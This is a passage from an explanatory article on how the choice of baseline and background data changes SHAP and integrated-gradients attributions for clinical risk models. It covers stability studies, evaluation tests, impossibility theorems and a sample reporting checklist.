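With a background dataset, attributions can change even after everyone has agreed on the reference population. For a weighted sum, the expected amount of noise is easy to calculate. The attributions vary between samples only because the background mean does. If each sample contains K randomly chosen patients, the standard deviation of feature i's attribution across samples is

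|w_i| × s_i / √K

where w_i is the feature's weight and s_i its standard deviation in the population.

In the invented risk score, the standard deviations are again 15 for age and 20 for pressure. With 30 background patients, the attribution to age varies around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.11, and the attribution to pressure varies around 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.07. If age and pressure are unrelated in the population, pressure gets the larger attribution in about 6 per cent of samples of 30 and about 0.3 per cent of samples of 100. But if the two attributions were only 0.05 apart on average, their order would reverse in about a quarter of samples of 100.

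Real models with many features can be much less stable. In *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts arm lymphoedema, a lasting swelling, after radiotherapy for breast cancer. The model has 207 if-then rules over 79 attributes, such as BMI and the number of lymph nodes removed. The researchers ran SHAP five times for each of 3,670 patients, each time with a new random background of 30 people, and compared every pair of runs.

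The average rank correlation was 0.592, and the average Jaccard index for the ten highest-ranked attributes was 0.433, which means that two top-ten lists for the same patient typically shared about six attributes. Two random lists of ten from 79 attributes would share only one or two, so the explanations contained a real signal. Still, about four of the ten main reasons given for a patient's predicted risk would have been different in another run.

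Some of this variation may come from the sampling of attribute combinations rather than from the background. Each run tried only 300 combinations of present and absent attributes, out of about 6 × 10²³ possible ones, and a different selection can change the estimate even with the same 30 people. Repeating the runs with a fixed background would show how much this contributed. The form of the model probably also lowers the rank correlation. Each rule has 3.5 conditions on average, so many of the 79 attributes may have little effect on a given prediction, and the order of their near-zero attributions is almost arbitrary. Changes in that order wouldn't matter to a doctor, but they explain the differences among the top ten less well.

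### Background size and rare events

Larger background samples should give steadier attributions. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found this for both SHAP values and rankings, though with only one dataset and one deep-learning model. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) measured the effect in a system that monitors cardiac intensive care patients. Every five minutes, the system uses 86 features to estimate the risk that a patient will deteriorate within 12 hours. Boulanger applied SHAP to the tree-based part of the system and drew ten random backgrounds of each size from the five-minute windows in the training data.

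| Windows in the background | Jaccard index, top five features | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.776 | 0.857 |
| 50 | 0.825 | 0.900 |
| 100 | 0.869 | 0.938 |
| 200 | 0.882 | 0.931 |
| 500 | 0.870 | 0.931 |

These explanations are far more stable than those for breast radiotherapy. SHAP can calculate Shapley values exactly for tree models once the background is fixed, which removes one source of noise. If two top-five lists never differ by more than one feature, an index of 0.869 means they differ in about four out of ten comparisons. With 25 windows, they differ in about two out of three.

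Boulanger takes the levelling-off at 100 as support for using 100 windows in the system. The levelling-off is surprising, because going from 100 to 500 windows should cut the sampling noise by more than half. Ten redraws may be too few to show the improvement. Or SHAP's default limit of 100 background rows may have applied. In that case, SHAP would have reduced the larger backgrounds to 100 windows before the calculation began, and the results for 100, 200 and 500 would differ only by chance.

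The background's composition matters as well as its size. Only 4.4 per cent of the windows come before a deterioration, so a random sample of 100 contains four or five of them on average. The explanation therefore compares each patient mostly with patients who were not about to deteriorate. This mix reflects the unit accurately, but about a third of random samples of 25 windows include no window before a deterioration, compared with about 1 per cent of samples of 100. A sample without any probably has a lower average prediction, so the attributions have to add up to a larger total.

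An analyst could avoid this by drawing equal numbers of windows with and without a deterioration, but that would change the baseline and make its average prediction much higher.

Attributions were steadier for the eight of the 86 features that record how staff documented and managed the patient's care, such as how long ago a nurse last wrote a note. With 100 windows, the standard deviation of these attributions across redraws was about 5 per cent of their average size, compared with 23 per cent for all features. Boulanger had expected the opposite, since these features vary little and their small contributions seemed easy to disturb. This may be partly because two of the eight were zero in every window, so their attributions could not change.

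A stable attribution is not necessarily useful. In a sample of 180 windows with raised risk, one of these eight features had the largest attribution in 42 per cent of windows. The most common was the length of the patient's stay in intensive care, which a doctor already knows.

### When the first feature changes

The monitoring system turns its attributions into a short alert that names only two features, and overlap among the top five does not show how often those two change. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined the highest-ranked features in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. They used several kinds of model and four datasets, two on credit, one on income and one on diabetes. For each case they ran SHAP five times, each with a different random background of 100 cases.

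For a transformer adapted to tabular data, two runs for the same borrower gave different top features 42.9 per cent of the time on the larger credit dataset, which has 45,000 borrowers and ten features. With only ten features, each run could try every combination of present and absent features, so most of this variation probably comes from the background. For the same type of model on the diabetes data and the smaller credit dataset, the usual top feature ranked first in about 96 to 97 per cent of runs.

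The attribution values hardly changed. Hwang and colleagues also measured the straight-line distance between two sets of attributions and compared it with the distance between randomly generated ones. In every dataset, almost no pair of runs was further apart than the random ones. The rankings still changed because several features had attributions of similar size, as in the invented example where a gap of 0.05 often reversed. A bar chart of the attributions would have looked much the same each time, even though the feature named as "the main reason" would have changed.

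Feature rankings can be unstable even when the prediction is confident. Explanations were generally less stable when the predicted probability was between 40 and 60 per cent than when it was below 10 or above 90, but several models showed the reverse on the larger credit dataset. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the attributions in such cases are small and close together, so a little noise can reorder them. The same could happen for a patient whose predicted risk is close to the average, because there is little difference from the average to divide among the features.

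The main source of instability depended on the size of the training data. On the two smaller datasets, with 392 and 988 cases, retraining the model from a different random start usually changed the explanations more than redrawing the background did. Redrawing the background had more effect on the two larger datasets, which had about 45,000 cases each. A hospital that trains a model on a few hundred patients may therefore gain little from a larger background if retraining would change the explanations anyway.

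Attributions also take longer to compute with larger backgrounds. For the larger credit dataset, Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 borrowers with 100 background cases. The calculation runs the model on every combination of features for every background case, which came to about 920 million runs. A background of 1,000 cases would therefore take roughly ten times as long.

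### Both kinds of change on one scale

Hwang and colleagues found that summarising the data with k-means clustering and using the cluster centres as the background greatly reduced the variation between runs. But the centres are averages rather than real cases, so this shortcut changes the kind of baseline. The researchers measured this change on the same scale as the sampling noise.

They compared each explanation with one that used the whole training set as its background. On the larger credit dataset, explanations that used 100 random borrowers were an average distance of 0.006 to 0.010 from this reference, depending on the model. Explanations that used group averages were more stable but consistently different from the reference, at an average distance of 0.026 to 0.051, roughly three to eight times as large. For a decision tree, the top three features differed from the reference by more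 than a chosen threshold in 6 per cent of comparisons with random borrowers and 89 per cent with group averages.

A decision tree may be especially sensitive to this replacement because averaging can move a case across one of its thresholds. Group averages were also farther from the reference in many of the other model and dataset combinations that Hwang and colleagues tried, though some of the neural network results include differences in the model's output unrelated to the background.

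Even 100 group averages keep much more of a population's variety than one average patient does. The experiment did not test a baseline of one average patient. For a model with thresholds, that baseline could produce a larger gap than any the experiment measured.

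## Testing, choosing and reporting a baseline

Two baselines can give the same patient different attributions, but measuring the difference doesn't show which baseline is better. Researchers designed most attribution tests to compare methods, but an analyst can also use them to compare baselines by keeping the method fixed and changing the baseline. Nobody has a list of correct attributions for a real clinical model, so every test needs some other standard to score against.

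### Removing the top-ranked features

An ablation test, or deletion test, removes features in order of attribution, and a faster fall in the output suggests that the attributions found the features that matter. Sturmfels and colleagues ran such a test on 1,000 photographs that a network had classified correctly, ranking pixels by attributions computed with several baselines. They replaced each removed pixel with an average value or with the matching pixel from a blurred copy. Baselines drawn from the training images or from uniform random noise beat most of the others. A blurred baseline did as well as these when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones.

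That last result points to a circularity, because the replacement value is itself a baseline. The circularity is complete in a weighted sum, where replacing x_i with r_i lowers the output by w_i (x_i − r_i), which is exactly the attribution to feature i with r as the baseline.

In the invented risk score for age and blood pressure, for example, setting blood pressure to zero lowers the 70-year-old patient's score more than setting age to zero, so the ranking from the zero baseline does better. The ranking from the average-patient baseline does better if features are replaced with their population averages instead, because replacing age then lowers the score more than replacing blood pressure.

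Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that, for a linear model, gradient times input and integrated gradients are among the best methods when the test replaces values with zero. When the test adds uniform random noise instead, the best methods use only the slopes. The researchers also compared more than 15 methods on an image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs, and the ranking changed with the replacement value.

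An insertion test instead starts from an "empty" image and adds the top-ranked pixels. Its rankings were more stable, but Picard and colleagues distrust them because about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far from anything in the training data. The test may therefore mainly measure how the network handles such images.

One study looked for a replacement that removes information while keeping the image realistic, and found that the usual ones trade one goal for the other. When an entire image was replaced, the network still confidently predicted a class for most of the replacements, so an image that looks empty to a person may not be empty to the model. Filling the gap with generated content can add more of the evidence the model relies on. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a generator that removes the dog will paint in more snow.

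Correlated features weaken the test further, because the model can still infer a removed pixel from its neighbours, so Sturmfels and colleagues also removed a whole box around the centre of the attributions. All the baselines then did about equally well, and only slightly better than random noise, perhaps because most photographs have their subject in the middle.

An ablation test can still be useful after the analyst has chosen a baseline for other reasons. If the test replaces features with their values from that baseline, it checks whether the attribution ranking describes the model's behaviour relative to it.

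### Overlap with what a doctor would mark

With medical images, an analyst can also test a baseline by having a doctor outline the lesion and measuring how much of the attribution falls inside the outline. Geiger and colleagues scored their counterfactual baselines this way. The score measures agreement with the doctor, but the model may have relied on something other than the lesion.

Sturmfels and colleagues demonstrate this with altered pictures of handwritten digits. They set the brightness of the top left corner to 255 × y/9, where y is the digit, so the corner is black for a 0 and white for a 9. A network trained on these pictures was more than 99 per cent accurate, and removing the corner patch from the test pictures confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. Expected gradients highlighted the corner, while a simple edge detector highlighted the outline of the digit. An overlap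 test would score the edge detector higher, even though the edge detector doesn't use the network.

Planting a clue in this way can expose a bad baseline because the analyst already knows part of the correct answer. For example, the corner of every 0 is black, so integrated gradients with a black baseline would give that corner an attribution of zero and miss the clue for one of the ten digits.

*XAI-Units* extends the idea with small, hand-built networks whose workings are fully known. In one of them, a value of zero carries meaning, as a heart rate of zero would in a clinic. Gradient times input, which has a built-in baseline of zero, had a mean squared error of 11.9 on this network, while integrated gradients had no error. However, the benchmark calculates its correct answers by setting inputs to a reference value, usually zero, so even when a model is fully known, someone has to choose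 a reference before a feature's contribution can be determined.

### Retraining the model

A fall in the output during an ablation test could mean that the removed features were informative, or only that the altered input was unlike the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, separate these explanations by retraining. In every training and test image, they replace the top-ranked pixels with the average colour. They then train new networks from scratch and measure the loss of accuracy.

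The original network was 76.68 per cent accurate on ordinary photographs. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, but networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from its unfamiliarity with the altered photographs. The researchers argue that a replacement value is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way.

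In the main experiments, integrated gradients with a black baseline did no better than a random ranking. No other baseline was tried, so the result doesn't show whether the method or the baseline caused the poor performance.

Retraining also changes what the test measures. The retrained network is a different model from the one in use, and *GANMEX* (2020) notes that the result measures the dataset's key features more than the particular model. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) points out that the test is about which features matter for accuracy in general, whereas a clinician wants an explanation of one prediction. Even with retraining, the analyst still has to decide how to remove a feature.

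Redundant features cause the most trouble when the retraining test is used on medical records. Suppose a model uses creatinine and ignores urea, another blood test of kidney function that tends to rise with it. Correct attributions would credit creatinine. But a model retrained without creatinine could use urea and stay almost as accurate, so the test would rate the correct attributions as poor. Sturmfels and colleagues describe the same problem with two unnamed features.

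According to *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), pixels with negative attributions can also distort the result by leaking information about the object they lie on.

*GANMEX* uses retraining to compare baselines for questions of the form "why this class and not that one?" For each pair of classes, the test removes the features that the attributions rank highest and trains a new classifier to tell the two classes apart. Baselines generated to resemble the other class did better than zeros or expected gradients. This is some evidence that a baseline should match the question, although the test used the same pairwise comparison that these baselines were designed for.

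### Randomising the model

Randomisation tests show whether attributions depend on the model. The analyst replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, or trains it on shuffled labels, and checks that the attributions change. Sarpong and Commey list integrated gradients as passing both versions and describe such tests as necessary but not sufficient.

Tests that check whether attributions change when the model's weights change are little help in choosing a baseline. In a weighted sum, the attribution for feature i is w_i (x_i − b_i), where w_i is the weight, x_i is the patient's value and b_i is the baseline's value. Changing the weight therefore changes the attribution for any baseline that differs from the patient on that feature, so zero, the average patient and a healthy volunteer would all pass.

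An attribution method can also fail a test when its map is correct. Sturmfels and colleagues made images of digits in which the brightness of randomly scattered noise indicated the digit. Expected gradients produced similar-looking maps for a network with over 99 per cent accuracy and for an untrained one. The trained network's map was correct, because the network used the noise to identify the digit.

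### Scoring by attribution error

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, reject both ablation and overlap tests. Overlap, they argue, assumes that the model sees as people do. Ablation breaks up the relationships between features: a child needs two parents, so removing either parent would seem to earn that parent all the credit. They propose to score attributions by

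attribution error = | sum of attributions − (f(x) − f(b)) |

On a network that finds objects in photographs, a one-step gradient method had an error of 0.98 in the predicted class probability. Integrated gradients, applied to features from a late layer of the network, had an error of 0.03. Cui and Fan concede that the comparison isn't strictly fair, because the two methods use different baselines.

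A large attribution error is a good reason to distrust a calculation. But the error only measures departures from completeness, which integrated gradients satisfies for every baseline, so it approaches zero with enough steps whichever one the analyst picks. Cui and Fan let the user choose any input as the baseline. A bad division of the total can also have zero error. In the invented risk score, the patient's total relative to the average patient is 1.0, and attributing all of it to pressure and none to age would give an error of zero.

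Doing without a baseline is not a way out. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* shows that requiring completeness without one leads to a contradiction.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether a person can use an attribution to work out how the model would respond to a small change in a feature. For example, a patient might want to know whether lowering their blood pressure a little would lower their risk score.

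The main theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline, or minus its average output over the baselines if there are several. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

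The theorem also needs two assumptions:

- The feature can take values on both sides of the small range in question, and the baseline lies at least partly outside that range.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to include ones that behave in either of two ways near the patient and follow joined-up straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models don't.

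Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the attribution can reliably tell the two behaviours apart. Suppose the reader wants to detect models whose score falls as the feature rises. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting such a model, and specificity is the chance of raising no false alarm about a model whose score rises, both taken for the worst-case model. The theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

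A coin toss, with 0.5 for each, does as well.

The proof relies on the distance between the patient and the baseline. With one feature, completeness makes the attribution equal to f(x) − f(b), so changing the model near the baseline changes the attribution but not the model's behaviour near the patient. In the invented models below, the score depends only on systolic pressure and follows straight lines between the points shown. The patient's pressure is 150, the baseline is 130, and each model's last line continues beyond 150.

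| Model | Score at 130 | Score at 145 | Score at 150 | Attribution | Effect of a small rise in pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 0.4 | Score rises |
| B | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | Score falls |
| C | 3.5 | 2.9 | 3.0 | −0.5 | Score rises |

Models A and B have the same attribution but respond in opposite ways. Model C responds identically to Model A near the patient, but its attribution has the opposite sign. All three attributions still correctly account for the difference between a pressure of 150 and one of 130.

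The result holds for every baseline that meets the first assumption, so choosing a better baseline doesn't help. The slope at the patient's own value does answer the question if the change is small enough, and it needs no baseline.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions might do better on real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average result for a simple family of curves. In that family, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope at least a quarter of the time. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) wrongly describes the worst-case theorem as showing that completeness and linearity are incompatible. That paper's own theorem is about ranking closely correlated features when the ranking should also stay stable across trained models.

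### What their experiments found about the mean

Bilodeau and colleagues tested the theory on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They varied one feature at a time around a case's own value, by up to 10 per cent of the feature's range. They then used the attributions to predict whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment.

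One study compared integrated gradients using a baseline of zeros, which was the average of the standardised data, with integrated gradients using each feature's lowest value. The average baseline generally did worse, though both were often close to random guessing.

The way the researchers predicted the direction of the response explains at least part of this apparent evidence against the average patient. They looked only at whether the attribution exceeded some threshold. With the lowest value as the baseline, x_i − b_i is never negative, so in a weighted sum the attribution has the same sign as the weight. With the mean as the baseline, the attribution has the opposite sign to the weight for everyone below average. In the invented risk score, a patient with a pressure of 110 gets −0.4 for pressure against the average of 130, although raising the pressure would raise the score. A reader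 who knows that the patient is below average can allow for this, but the experiment's rule did not use that information.

The experiment therefore shows that an attribution against the mean is poor advice about what to change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task and querying the model directly. To find out what happens at a pressure of 140, the analyst can enter 140 and read the new score.

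Such queries can come with guarantees. Suppose the output never changes by more than the input does, and the analyst wants to know whether a 5 per cent change in one feature can move the output by more than 1 per cent. By the formula for these guarantees, five random queries would detect such an effect about 92 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. For ten features that change together, a similar guarantee requires about 20,000 queries.

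### When the question settles the baseline

None of these tests can identify a baseline that is best for all purposes, and there may not be one. The choice still isn't arbitrary, because the right baseline depends on the question. A six-year-old's height can be compared with that of other six-year-olds or with that of ten-year-olds. Both comparisons have correct answers, and the difference between those answers doesn't make measuring height unreliable.

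Sarpong and Commey apply this reasoning to attributions. They regard dependence on the baseline as correct behaviour unless a researcher hides the baseline or presents the result as the one true attribution, in which case they regard it as a failure. If a doctor asks why a patient's score is higher than that of an average patient on the ward, using a baseline of zeros would answer a different question.

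This is a good reply to the complaint that the numbers depend on the baseline, but it has limits. The question determines the total, f(x) − f(b), but not how to divide it among the features, where integrated gradients and the Shapley value can disagree. It also leaves open choices that sound like details, such as whether "average" means the mean or the median. And the reply doesn't answer Bilodeau and colleagues, who ask an equally well-posed question about small changes, for which an attribution is the wrong tool.

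### Checking a baseline for a clinical model

Because there is no test for picking the baseline, the analyst has to start from the question and write it down before computing anything. "Why is the risk high?" is too vague because it doesn't include a reference, as "Why is this patient's score higher than that of an average patient in this unit?" does. With the reference stated, a clinician can say whether this is the question they meant to ask.

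Suppose a deterioration score is lactate times heart rate divided by 100. A patient with a lactate of 3.2 mmol/L and a heart rate of 110 scores 3.52. The unit's average patient has a lactate of 3.0 and a heart rate of 90.

The next step is to run the model on the baseline. In this example the output is 2.70, which leaves 0.82 to explain. The analyst should compare this output with the average output for the unit's real patients, here 2.80, because the two can be far apart. A baseline with a surprisingly high or low output may not represent what its name suggests. If the question is about a neutral prediction, the baseline's output has to match that prediction.

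The baseline should also be plausible as a patient. The analyst can check it for fractions in yes-or-no fields, values outside the observed range and combinations that no patient could have. It may also help to compare the baseline's score with those of the 20 real patients closest to it. If the model gives all of them about 1.2 but gives the baseline 2.70, the baseline's score is probably an artifact of how the model interpolates between patients.

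The analyst should then repeat the calculation with other reasonable baselines. A few very high lactate values typically pull the mean above the median. Suppose the unit's median patient has a lactate of 2.4 and a heart rate of 90.

| Reference | Output | Attribution to lactate | Attribution to heart rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average patient in the unit (3.0, 90) | 2.70 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
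| Real patients in the unit, marginal rule | 2.80 (average) | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Median patient in the unit (2.4, 90) | 2.16 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.36 |
| Average healthy person (1.0, 70) | 0.70 | 1.98 | 0.84 | 2.82 |

Comparing the patient with a healthy person addresses a different question, so the larger attributions in that row are no cause for concern. The difference between the mean and the median is more of a problem. Both fairly describe a typical patient in the unit, but heart rate ranks first with one and lactate with the other, so an honest explanation would not call either measurement the main reason for the score. The attribution to heart rate itself barely depends on which of the unit's references the analyst picks.

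Drawing new background samples shows how much of a result is noise. If lactate has a standard deviation of 1.5 among the unit's patients, about one in six random backgrounds of 100 patients would make the attribution to lactate negative. With 1,000 patients, a negative attribution is very unlikely.

An analyst comparing methods should keep the baseline fixed. Sarpong and Commey suggest first confirming that both methods explain the same output using the same features, then comparing their baselines and their rules for absent features, and then measuring each method's approximation error. Only disagreement that remains after these checks should be attributed to the methods themselves.

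If one patient's reference is the unit mean and another's is the unit median, a difference in their lactate attributions may come entirely from the references. References matched to each patient's age are reasonable, but the explanation has to mention them.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. They offer it as a proposal, and it has no official standing. It asks researchers to state:

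1. the model and the exact output explained, such as a probability or a log-odds
2. what counts as a feature, and whether the display keeps the signs
3. the baseline, or the distribution of baselines and the number of samples
4. the rule for absent features
5. the path or the sampling strategy
6. which axioms the method satisfies
7. the approximation error, random seeds and variation between runs
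8. the result of a randomisation test
9. a measure of faithfulness and a measure of stability
10. known weaknesses that apply to the case.

The checklist omits the clinical question, the model's output at the baseline and the results with other baselines. A clinician needs all three to interpret the numbers, so the sample report below for the invented deterioration score includes them.

| Item | Sample entry |
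|---|---|
| Question | Why is this patient's score higher than that of an average patient in this unit? |
| Model and output | Lactate × heart rate ÷ 100; the raw score, 3.52 |
| Features and display | Lactate 3.2 mmol/L, heart rate 110 beats per minute; signed values in score points |
| Baseline | Mean of 2,000 past patients in this unit: lactate 3.0, heart rate 90; output 2.70 |
| Method | Integrated gradients along a straight line; absent features take the baseline's values |
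| Attributions | Heart rate +0.62, lactate +0.20 |
| Completeness | Attributions sum to 0.82, which equals 3.52 − 2.70 |
| Randomisation test | Omitted, because the formula is known |
| Direct queries | Setting heart rate to 90 lowers the score by 0.64; setting lactate to 3.0 lowers it by 0.22 |
| Other baselines | Median patient (2.4, 90): lactate +0.80, heart rate +0.56, so the order reverses |
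| Other samples | Standard deviation across samples of 2,000 patients: lactate 0.03, heart rate 0.01 |
| Known weaknesses | Each attribution depends on the baseline values of both features; none estimates the effect of treatment |

Few clinicians would read all of this at a bedside, so most of it can stay in the model's documentation. The screen could show a shorter version: "The score is 3.52, compared with 2.70 for this unit's average patient. Heart rate adds 0.62 and lactate adds 0.20. Lactate ranks first if the comparison is with the median patient."
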